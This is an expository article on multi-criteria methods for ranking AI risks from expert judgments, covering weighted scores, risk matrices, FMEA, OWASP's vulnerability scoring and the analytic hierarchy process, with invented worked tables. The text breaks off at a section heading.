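# Multi-criteria methods for ranking AI risks from expert judgments

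## How a multi-criteria ranking of AI risks is built

A multi-criteria ranking of AI risks orders possible harms, such as AI-enabled fraud or the use of AI in weapons, by several criteria at once. These usually include how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether it could be undone, how many people it would reach, and how much a given effort would reduce it. Experts judge each risk on each criterion, and a formula combines their judgments into one list. Different formulas can produce different lists from the same judgments.

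### Why organisations rank risks, and why they ask experts

Organisations usually rank risks because they lack the resources to treat them all at once. In its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that no organisation can prevent every failure, and that expecting to do so wastes scarce resources and makes triage harder. NIST therefore wants the highest risks to get the most urgent attention, with the order of treatment based on impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. It makes an exception where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. Development and deployment should then stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. In a later draft, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST gives executives a general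 reason to compare risks: once an organisation describes different risks in comparable financial, mission and reputational terms, its leaders can divide resources between them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives similar advice in *Risk management* (2018), the standard better known as ISO 31000, but it is less of a recipe than its readers sometimes suppose. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit the standard with a rule: rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The 2018 text contains no such rule. ISO asks an organisation to define its own criteria for the significance of a risk, in line with its values, objectives and resources, and to decide how it will measure consequences and likelihood. The organisation then compares its analysis with those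 criteria and writes a treatment plan that states the order of work. So an organisation can follow ISO 31000 and use almost any of the methods in dispute here. (The standard is under revision; a ballot on a new draft opened at ISO in January 2026.)

Rankings of AI risks draw on expert judgment because many of these risks cannot be ranked from counts of past events. A car insurer can rank hazards from its claims. Fraud and privacy violations happen daily, so they could in principle be counted too, but nobody has a record of AI-enabled attacks that killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues point out that data on many AI risks are limited and that the field changes quickly, so even a good record may describe systems no longer in use. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques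 then usually gives more insight than one. NIST adds that an organisation's inability to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. An organisation that ranked only the risks it could count would in effect give every unmeasured risk a score of zero.

In the largest recent exercise of this kind, Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, a form of anonymous consultation in rounds. In each round the experts gave ratings with their reasons, saw what their peers had answered, and could revise. The team describes its probabilities as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The same is true of the output of every method in this field, because combining beliefs with a formula does not turn them into measurements.

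### The five steps

Every multi-criteria method involves listing the risks, choosing the criteria, scoring each risk on each criterion, weighting the criteria and combining the results. A small study from outside AI shows these steps more clearly than most AI studies do. In *A Novel AHP-PRISM Risk Assessment Method*, Bognár and Benedek (2022) had experts rank ten groups of procurement incidents at a nuclear power plant, from late deliveries to server failures.

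A risk here is an item on the list to be ranked, which decision theorists would call an alternative. Drawing up the list already involves judgment. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from Slattery and colleagues, who had sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. The groups overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Slattery's team assigned each documented risk to the one group that fitted best. Politics can also shape a list. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework, while the experts in the Delphi study placed false information among the five most severe risks.

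A criterion is a respect in which the ranking compares risks. For the nuclear plant, experts compared incidents on three criteria: how often they happen, how much they damage business processes, and how hard they are to detect. Asking experts a different question can produce a very different order. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 when experts rated severity, but 8th when they named the three risks that concerned them most. The change of question doesn't account for the whole gap, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but could name any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations: risks outside one's own field may be more salient, or the experts may care about something that the severity scale misses.

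The score is the number a risk receives on one criterion, and it can be absolute or relative. The Delphi study used an absolute scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with a description of each level. Bognár and Benedek used a relative scale. They had experts compare the incident groups two at a time, then rescaled the results so that the lowest group on each criterion received 1 and the highest received 4. A 4 for severity at the plant therefore means only that a group was the most severe of the ten, and one group would receive it even if all ten were trivial.

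A weight sets how much a criterion counts in the total, and by convention the weights sum to 1. The experts or the body that commissioned the ranking may choose the weights. An analyst who simply adds up raw scores gives every criterion the same weight, even if no one decided that they should be equal.

The last step is to choose a rule for combining each risk's scores. The most common is the additive score, which multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results. Other rules multiply the scores together. Bognár and Benedek combined the three criteria in pairs and kept the highest of the three results. They did this with sums, products and sums of squares, using the same expert judgments each time. "Environmental risks", meaning outside events that neither the plant nor its supplier controls, ranked first with all three methods. "Incorrect fulfillment", in which a supplier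 delivers the wrong quantity or quality, ranked second with sums and products but fourth with sums of squares.

### An invented table of four risks

The following table shows only the first three steps. The names are shortened from the list that Saeri and colleagues used, and the scores are invented.

| Risk (invented scores, 1 to 5) | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Breadth | Tractability |
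|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Loss of privacy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Overreliance | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A higher number is worse on the first four criteria, such as irreversibility, which measures how hard the harm is to undo. On tractability, a 5 means that a given effort would reduce the risk a great deal, so a high score is both good news about the risk and a reason to work on it first. In the invented table, fraud is likely, fairly mild and easy to reduce, while a weapons attack is unlikely, grave and hard to prevent. Any formula that ranks these two risks depends on a judgment about how to trade off such differences.

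### What the numbers permit

Whether scores can be meaningfully added or multiplied depends on the type of scale they are on. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions in 1946, and three of his scale types matter here. An ordinal scale gives only order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with degrees Celsius, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Deaths, dollars and probabilities are on ratio scales.

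A 1 to 5 rating is ordinal unless someone has shown that its steps are equal. In the Delphi study's rubric, a "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, a "severe" one up to a million deaths, and a "catastrophic" one more than that. The substantial level covers about two powers of ten and the severe level, if it begins where the other ends, about four, so the levels are unevenly spaced even on a logarithmic scale. Saeri and colleagues report mean severities, such as 3.49 out of 5 for each of their top three risks, although taking a mean assumes equal steps. They also acknowledge that a level's descriptions may not match across different kinds of harm. For example, an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

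Multiplying scores can produce a ranking that depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose that one risk scores 5 and 1 on two criteria rated from 1 to 5, and another scores 2 and 2. Their products are 5 and 4, so the first risk ranks higher. If the same five levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the scores become 4 and 0 for the first risk and 1 and 1 for the second. The products are then 0 and 1, and the order reverses even though no expert has changed an opinion. Products are therefore safe only on ratio scales. Adding the scores gives the same order under either numbering (6 against 4 becomes 4 against 2), but it requires equal steps between levels. If the experts' second level were really at 3.5 rather than 2, with the third and fourth levels between 3.5 and 5, the sums would be 6 and 7 and the second risk would rank higher. Sums therefore require interval scales, and weights that the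 analyst adjusts whenever a criterion's units change.

Both rules also permit compensation, in which a high score on one criterion offsets a low score on another. Under an additive score, the rate of exchange between criteria is constant across the scale. If severity has a weight of 0.4 and breadth a weight of 0.2, a two-point gain in breadth always offsets a one-point loss in severity. With equal weights, a risk that scores 5 and 1 ties with one that scores 3 and 3.

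Some compensation between criteria is hard to avoid when ranking risks. If nothing could offset severity, the gravest harm would come first however remote it was, and likelihood would only break ties. Yet full compensation can rank a catastrophic risk below a frequent nuisance that is widespread and easy to fix, which is undesirable in a list meant to guide protection. Some rules therefore limit compensation. NIST's instruction to halt when a catastrophic risk is present applies whatever the scores on other criteria. The pair rule of Bognár and Benedek sets a milder limit by keeping the strongest pair of scores. Environmental risks at the plant scored 4.00 for severity, 3.82 for occurrence and 1.22 for difficulty of detection, so the low third score did not affect the result.

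### Where the methods come from

None of these methods was developed for AI. The US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949 to help engineers list how a system could fail and what each failure would do. Later users, notably car makers, ranked failures by the risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, occurrence and detectability. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership and so let later analysts record judgments such as "about 3, between 2 and 4". *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, used decision theory to set out the conditions under which values on separate criteria can be added together. Also in the 1970s, Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights and scores by comparing two items at a time. *Analytic hierarchy process*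 (Borrelli, 2015) describes the essence of AHP as its use of human judgments, and not just the underlying information, as inputs, which helps explain its appeal in a field with so little data.

### Four positions

Current advice on ranking AI risks draws on these sources and falls into four camps. Advocates of weighted scoring want stated weights and a sum that anyone can check. Advocates of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) think people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Advocates of fuzzy methods think experts' views are rarely as exact as a single number, so they carry that vagueness through the calculation. A fourth camp would drop the weights and ask experts directly how much harm to expect and how likely it is, much as Saeri and colleagues did. The camps disagree about which criteria to include, whether the weights experts state are meaningful, and whether adding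 or splitting one risk should be allowed to change the order of the others. They also disagree about how much a ranking can change under such choices before it is too unstable to publish as a single list.

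## The case for weighted scores

The best argument for a weighted score is that anyone can find out why one risk ranks above another. If the five criteria in the invented table each have a weight of 0.2, loss of privacy scores 3.6, fraud 3.4, overreliance 3.2, and weapons and cyberattacks 3.0. A reader can see why weapons ranks last by comparing its row with the one for privacy. Weapons gains 0.4 on severity and 0.2 on irreversibility, but loses 0.6 on likelihood, 0.4 on tractability and 0.2 on breadth. A reader who thinks the experts were too gloomy about tractability can work out that their score of 1 would have to rise to 4 for weapons to draw level with privacy. An expert who ranks the risks directly also trades severity against likelihood, but nobody else can see how much weight each one got.

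Weighted scoring also takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Scoring 24 risks on five criteria takes 120 judgments and five weights, and a spreadsheet can then calculate the totals. Comparing every pair of risks on every criterion would take 1,380 judgments. If an organisation keeps its formula and weights from one year to the next, a risk's total can change only if someone changed a score.

Published weights let readers work out how much each input can affect a ranking. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains a top ten of security risks for applications built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote had a weight of 75% and data from 6,639 recorded incidents had the other 25%. If both inputs ran from 0 to 1, a risk with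 full marks in the vote and none in the data would score 0.75, and a risk with full marks in the data would need more than 0.67 in the vote to beat it. The data could therefore move an entry only when they differed sharply from the vote. This happened with misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It rose two places, to seventh in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

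Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that a model then follows, stayed first although the databases hold few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed and are recorded. A sceptic could object that the same reasoning would discount the incident record of any well-defended risk, and that OWASP applied it to an entry the voters already favoured. Readers can raise this objection only because the project disclosed both inputs and their weights.

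### When scores may be added

In symbols, a risk with scores x₁ to xₙ on n criteria, whose weights are w₁ to wₙ, has the additive score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The condition that justifies this sum is mutual preferential independence, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It requires that, for any group of criteria, when two risks tie on all the others, which risk is worse depends only on their scores within the group, not on the scores they share outside it. With at least three criteria and some technical assumptions, a sum can represent someone's judgments if and only if those judgments meet this condition.

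It is easy to find AI risks whose ranking an additive score cannot reproduce. An AI system that handles benefit claims might have two faults. The hidden fault affects a moderate number of claimants and is very hard to detect. The obvious fault affects far more, but staff would notice it within a day. If the harm is an underpayment, which the agency can refund, the hidden fault is plausibly worse, because the agency would soon find the obvious one and repay everybody. If the harm is the publication of medical records, the obvious fault is worse, because it exposes more records and nobody can recall them. Each fault's breadth and detectability are the same in both cases. Irreversibility rises by the same amount for both faults, yet their order reverses. No choice of weights in an additive score can produce this reversal, because adding the same amount to two totals never changes which is larger.

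An analyst can sometimes repair such a failure by redefining the criteria. For example, "harm that remains after staff have corrected the error" could replace breadth, detectability and irreversibility. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that each level can be given a number so that the sums rank the risks correctly. The experts' labels 1 to 5 may not be those numbers.

### Multiplying instead of adding

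Adding scores seems least appropriate for likelihood and severity. An impossible event poses no risk, yet an additive score still counts its severity. Risk analysts therefore usually multiply the two. If likelihood is a probability and severity is a number of deaths or dollars, the product is the expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead adds severity and likelihood in its draft scheme for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). But according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, one of the scheme's four scores, for how much capability the attacker gains, sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

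With weights, the general multiplicative score is

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

In a product of scores, the weights have to be exponents, because multiplying each score by its weight would change every risk's total by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. As long as no score is zero, the logarithm of the weighted product is a weighted sum of logarithms, so multiplying requires the same independence between criteria as adding does and wouldn't solve the problem in the benefits example.

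A risk matrix is a coarser version of the product. It is a table with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other, and each cell holds a priority such as low, medium or high. If an organisation treats products of 10 or more as high and products from 5 to 9 as medium, then loss of privacy and fraud are high in the invented table, and overreliance and weapons are medium.

FMEA's risk priority number is also a product, usually of scores from 1 to 10:

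risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A higher detection score means that the failure is harder to detect. Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid (2023), in *Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process*, applied it to the purchase of AI systems by public bodies in the United Arab Emirates. They drew up a list of risks from the literature and 40 interviews, then had fifteen experts supply the scores. Privacy and security, integration with existing systems, malfunction, and ethics came out as high priorities. (They preferred a fuzzy version of the number to the plain product.)

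The plain product can give very different risks the same score. On the severity scale that Alshehhi and colleagues printed, a 10 is a hazard that can injure people without warning, and a 4 is a failure too mild to injure anyone. A severity of 10 with an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 9 gives 360, and so does a severity of 4 with an occurrence of 9 and a detection score of 10. Such ties are common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products.

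A worse problem is that the scales rise in different ways. An occurrence score of 4 means one failure in 2,000 and an 8 means one in 20, so doubling the score multiplies the frequency by a hundred. The detection scale rises in equal steps of ten percentage points. Two equally severe failures therefore have the same risk priority number if one scores 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection and the other scores 8 for occurrence and 4 for detection. But at the midpoints of the detection levels, 75% of the rarer failures and 35% of the more common ones would go unnoticed, so the more common failure would go unnoticed about 47 times as often.

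### How recoding severity changes the order

The same weakness can reverse a ranking of AI risks. The table below shows two products of severity and likelihood, using the ratings from the invented table. The middle column uses the experts' original severity levels, and the right-hand column relabels those five levels as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

| Risk (invented scores) | Severity 1 to 5 × likelihood | Recoded severity × likelihood |
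|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 3 × 4 = 12 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Fraud | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Overreliance | 2 × 4 = 8 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |

Weapons moves from last to first although no expert has changed a judgment. An ordinal scale permits either coding because both keep the five levels in the same order. If the experts meant their scores only to show order, neither column is more correct.

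Part of the ranking is the same under any recoding. Overreliance must rank below both fraud and privacy, because fraud is equally severe and more likely, and privacy is equally likely and more severe. Decision theorists call this relation dominance, meaning that one risk scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on at least one. The order of the other four pairs, including all three that involve weapons, depends on the labels.

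Defenders of simple formulas can point out that the choice of rule often matters less than this. *A Novel AHP-PRISM Risk Assessment Method*, the nuclear-plant study, found that sums and products put all ten groups of incidents in the same order, and that sums of squares moved only three. But weapons moved because the coding changed, and the nuclear-plant study used the same coding in all three calculations, so its results are reassuring only about the choice of rule.

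### Cox's objections to risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard case against risk matrices. National and international standards had by then helped to spread them, but Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He then examined their mathematics.

One of his objections is that risk matrices have poor resolution. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%, because risks of very different sizes fall into the same cell. In the Delphi study's rubric, for example, a harm that killed 200 people and one that killed 900,000 would both count as "severe".

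Matrices can also rank hazards in the wrong order. In a discussion of Cox's proof, the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that when one hazard is rated medium and another high or low, some points in the higher-rated cell carry less risk than some points in the lower-rated one. For example, suppose a matrix measures frequency and severity from 0 to 1, splits each at 0.5, and rates a hazard low if both values fall below the split and medium if one of them exceeds it. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 rates low, although its expected harm is 0.14.

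Such reversals are most damaging when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Cox showed that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The invented table has this pattern, and most lists that range from everyday fraud to attacks that could kill a million people will have it too.

His remaining objections are that nobody can objectively assign a severity level to an event whose consequences are uncertain, and that an organisation cannot use the categories to decide how to divide its budget. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid might cause an hour's outage or a month's, and two analysts who picture different outcomes may give the same risk opposite ratings. A "high" rating also doesn't show how much risk a given sum of money would remove. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) expanded the list to 24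 problems and concluded that organisations should abandon matrices for fully quantitative methods.

### Three replies

The usual reply to Cox is that he attacked badly made matrices, and that a good one anchors each level to a definite quantity. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot complains that the only consequence table in Cox's article is a poor one and that the article doesn't properly describe likelihood levels. Anchors do reduce ambiguity, though perhaps less than one would hope. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even when they had guidelines on what the terms meant. That research concerns verbal descriptions, so it is stronger evidence against labels like "unlikely" than against numerical ones like "less than once in 100 years". But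 even perfect numerical anchors would not answer Cox's point about resolution, because agreeing on where a level begins and ends does not make it narrower. The same post cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4, so in practice people may use even fewer levels than the matrix offers.

A stronger reply is to space the levels logarithmically, so that each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor. If one step means a tenfold increase on both scales, multiplying the quantities amounts to adding the level numbers. Fraud and privacy in the invented table then score 7 each, and weapons and overreliance score 6 each. Weapons came first in the recoded table only because the recoding stretched severity and left likelihood unchanged. If a severity step instead means a hundredfold increase while a likelihood step stays tenfold, each severity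 level counts double, and weapons leads again with 11, ahead of privacy with 10, fraud with 9 and overreliance with 8. In general, weapons leads whenever a severity step covers more than one and a half times as many powers of ten as a likelihood step.

This replaces a dispute about labels with an empirical question about how much worse, and how much rarer, a level 5 harm is than a level 3 harm. It is a good answer to Cox, but experts who can say how many powers of ten separate two levels are already estimating harm and probability, and they could report those estimates directly instead of converting them into scores.

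The most modest defence of a matrix is that it is only for screening, where an organisation sorts a long list into a few groups and then studies the top group with better methods. Cox's conclusion allows this use, since he recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgments built into a matrix but did not call for a ban. However, screening can remove the wrong risk. With severity scored from 1 to 5, weapons has the lowest product in the invented table and would be removed first. A screen for AI risks should therefore keep every risk at the top severity level for further study, whatever its likelihood. This adds little work if few risks reach that level, and it prevents the most serious screening error.

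### Scoring schemes for AI vulnerabilities

Security teams have used simple scores for years to decide which software flaws to fix first. Their main tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether CVSS and three similar schemes could distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and had three language models rate every attack on every factor. The researchers then averaged and rounded the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. The results varied little between attacks, and the researchers concluded that many of the factors, especially CVSS's fixed categories, are poorly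 suited to such attacks.

The finding is only suggestive. Averaging three raters' scores and then rounding would hide real differences, and the models involved, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The study also measured only how widely the scores were spread, and random scores would also be widely spread. A fuller test would check whether attacks with higher scores do more harm.

OWASP has since built a scheme for AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals and act through external tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version of this Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026. An assessor begins with the flaw's CVSS score and then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory,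 changeable identity, links to other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The ten ratings count equally, and their total is the factor sum. Two formulas then give the result:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default), and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant away from its goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, and the factor sum is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the final score to 7.1.

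AIVSS has the virtues that advocates claim for simple scoring. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce all ten worked scores, and the working records the reason for every factor rating. This openness also makes the scheme's faults easy to find. OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" and gives the example of a database flaw, with a CVSS score of 8.0, that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. Yet the formula makes an agent's abilities add the most to the scores of the mildest flaws. With the default threat multiplier, an agent with full marks on all ten factors would add 1.9 points to the database flaw's score and 7.7 points to the score of the flaw in the online assistant, because the milder flaw starts further from 10.

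This also narrows the range of scores. Under CVSS, the ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and occupy all four severity bands, from low to critical. Under AIVSS, they run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. OWASP warns that its scores are not on an interval scale, tells users not to average them, and advises treating scores in the same band as equal. Anyone who follows that advice learns only that seven of the ten risks rank above the other three. The warning is sound, but it also applies to the ten ordinal ratings that the formula adds together.

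The constants also affect severity ratings. Strong safeguards multiply a score by 0.67, so a maximum score of 10.0 becomes 6.7 and the finding drops two levels, from critical to medium. OWASP says this multiplier is provisional and based on a consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The nearest thing to an outside check so far is a December 2025 survey of the project's own contributors. They rated access control violations the most severe of the ten risks, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked scores, access control shares third place, critical systems come seventh and goal manipulation comes last. The gap may partly arise because each worked score describes one scenario, while the survey asked about whole categories. A goal manipulation scenario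 in which the agent ran a power station would have started with a much higher CVSS score. The contributors' average ratings covered only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for scoring the risks on many factors, but it could equally mean that the contributors saw little difference between them.

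## The case for pairwise comparison: the analytic hierarchy process

The OWASP contributors' ratings may have been so close together because they rated each risk separately. Under the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), they would have compared the risks two at a time and said how much greater one was than the other.

### Why two at a time

Saaty (1990) argued in *How to make a decision* that the best way to focus judgment is to compare two things on one property and ignore everything else. An expert who rates the severity of a weapons attack as 5 has to remember what a 5 means and apply it the same way twenty risks later. When comparing the attack with a loss of privacy, the expert only has to think about those two risks.

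In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) cite the psychologist Arthur Blumenthal in support of pairwise comparison. Blumenthal distinguished comparative judgment, in which both stimuli are present, from absolute judgment, in which a person relates one stimulus to something held in memory. They add that rating also depends on comparison, because people must compare things before they can form a standard.

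Experts also don't need a unit to compare two harms. *Decision making with the analytic hierarchy process* (Saaty, 2008) presents AHP as a way to measure intangible things in relative terms, alongside things that have units. Deaths can be counted and financial losses measured in dollars, but damage to an election has no unit. Saeri and colleagues asked how many deaths would equal the systematic suppression of voters. A pairwise question lets an expert avoid naming that number, but an expert who calls one of these harms five times as severe as the other has still assumed a rate of exchange between them.

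Saaty's other argument for pairwise comparison is that redundant answers let an analyst check whether an expert's judgments are consistent. Five comparisons are enough to place six items on a scale, provided they link all six, but AHP uses all 15 possible comparisons, or n(n − 1)/2 for n items. Six direct ratings can't contradict one another, so an analyst can't tell from them whether the expert was tired or careless.

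There is fairly little published evidence that pairwise comparison gives accurate results. Saaty and colleagues describe an audience of about 30 people who agreed on how much more of one drink than another Americans consume. For all seven drinks, the shares derived from their answers were within about one percentage point of official figures, although the share for wine was nearly twice the true one. Vargas himself then compared seven Spanish cities by population and came within half a percentage point. These are the inventors' own demonstrations, and nobody in them estimated the shares directly, so they can't show that pairwise comparison is more accurate than rating. They also concern quantities that have true values and are familiar from daily life. Saaty and colleagues concede that validation is much harder when all the criteria are intangible, as they are for a good part of any list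 of AI risks.

### From comparisons to weights

AHP begins with a hierarchy that has the goal at the top, followed by the criteria, any sub-criteria, and the items to be ranked. In Saaty's best-known example, a family chooses between three houses on eight criteria, comparing each pair of criteria (28 pairs) and then each pair of houses on each criterion (24 pairs). A hierarchy saves work when there are many criteria, because people compare only criteria under the same heading. Sixteen criteria make 120 pairs in a single list, but only 30 in four groups of four (24 within the groups and 6 between them).

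Each answer is a number from 1 to 9. On Saaty's scale, 1 means that two items are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for judgments in between. AHP treats the numbers as ratios, so "moderately more important" means three times as important. Other writers word the scale differently. The textbook entry *Analytic hierarchy process*, for example, describes a 3 as "weakly more important". An expert could reasonably call one item weakly more important than another without believing that it matters three times as much.

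The answers go into a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each item. The entry aᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is how many times as much item i counts as item j. Every item equals itself, so the diagonal contains only 1s. The entries aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ are reciprocals. If severity counts 3 times as much as likelihood, then likelihood counts 1/3 as much as severity.

Saaty explains the next step with stones. Suppose that someone knows the weights w₁ to wₙ of n stones and fills the matrix with the true ratios, so that aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying each entry in row i by the weight of the stone in that column gives wᵢ every time, and the n results add up to n × wᵢ. For the whole matrix A and the whole list of weights w, this is

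A w = n w

A list of numbers that a matrix multiplies by a single factor, leaving their proportions unchanged, is called an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. Real judgments contain errors, so no list of weights fits them all exactly. AHP therefore solves

A w = λmax w

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and rescales w so that the weights sum to 1.

Saaty prefers the eigenvector to simpler calculations because it takes account of indirect comparisons. Severity may outweigh irreversibility directly, and also indirectly, by outweighing likelihood, which outweighs irreversibility. Squaring the matrix adds up these two-step comparisons, cubing it adds up the three-step ones, and as the power increases, the row totals approach the proportions of w. The main rival method multiplies the entries in each row and takes the nth root of the product. Saaty and colleagues argue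 that this can give the wrong order when judgments are inconsistent, though the two methods give the same weights when there are three items.

The same equation provides the check on contradictions. Judgments are perfectly consistent if every direct comparison equals the product of the comparisons that lead to it, so that aᵢₖ = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ. Saaty proved that λmax then equals n, and that it is larger than n in every other case. His consistency index is

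CI = (λmax − n) ÷ (n − 1)

The consistency ratio divides this index by the random index, which is the average CI of many matrices of the same size filled at random. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and random answers would give a ratio of 1 on average. Saaty accepts ratios up to about 0.10 and tries to improve the judgments if the ratio is higher.

### A worked matrix

Suppose an expert compares three criteria from the invented table. The expert judges severity to be three times as important as likelihood and five times as important as irreversibility, and likelihood to be three times as important as irreversibility.

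| Invented judgments | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.637 |
| Likelihood | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.258 |
| Irreversibility | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.105 |

Because there are only three criteria, the row products give the weights. The products are 15, 1 and 1/15, and their cube roots are 2.47, 1.00 and 0.41. Dividing each root by their sum, 3.87, gives the last column.

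Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105, or about 1.936. Dividing that by severity's weight gives a λmax of about 3.04, or 3.0385 without the rounding. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by 2, which is 0.0385 ÷ 2, or 0.019. The random index for three items in Saaty's examples is about 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.019 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.03. λmax slightly exceeds 3 because the expert's other two answers imply that severity outweighs irreversibility by 3 × 3 = 9, while the expert said 5.

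With these weights, the ratings in the invented table give weapons and cyberattacks a score of 3.97, loss of privacy 3.36, fraud 2.77 and overreliance 2.62. When all five criteria had equal weight, weapons came last, 0.6 points behind privacy, and it now leads privacy by 0.6. Only half of that change comes from AHP. The other half comes from leaving out breadth and tractability, on which weapons did badly. With equal weights on the remaining three criteria, weapons and privacy would tie at 3.67.

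### Comparing the risks themselves

That calculation used the ratings from 1 to 5 unchanged. A full AHP would also compare the risks in pairs on each criterion. 24 risks make 276 pairs per criterion, and Saaty advises against comparing more than nine things at once. He suggests grouping items of similar magnitude into clusters, with neighbouring clusters sharing one item to link their scales. The 24 risks would fit into clusters of nine, nine and eight, so each expert would make 100 comparisons per criterion instead of 276.

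Clusters also help when items differ greatly in size. Saaty warns that people can't usefully compare a football with Mount Everest, and his scale stops at 9. Some AI risks differ in severity by that much. If one harm is a million times as severe as another, an expert needs a chain of at least seven comparisons, because six factors of nine multiply to only about 530,000. Errors multiply along the chain, so an expert who overstates each of the seven comparisons by 20% ends up with a ratio 3.6 times the true one.

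Saaty offers a version that takes less work, which he calls absolute measurement, in which people compare the grades of a criterion instead of the items. In his staff appraisal example, the grades for an employee's potential had values of 0.750 for great, 0.171 for average and 0.078 for below average. Managers then only had to assign each employee a grade. A panel that did the same for 24 risks, on five criteria with five grades each, would make 10 comparisons between criteria, 50 comparisons between grades and 120 ratings.

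This version fixes a weakness of ordinary scores by having the experts judge the distance between "severe" and "catastrophic". Each risk's score also stays the same regardless of which other risks are on the list. When experts compare the risks directly with one another, adding a risk can change the order of the others, a long-disputed problem called rank reversal.

### How much the consistency ratio detects

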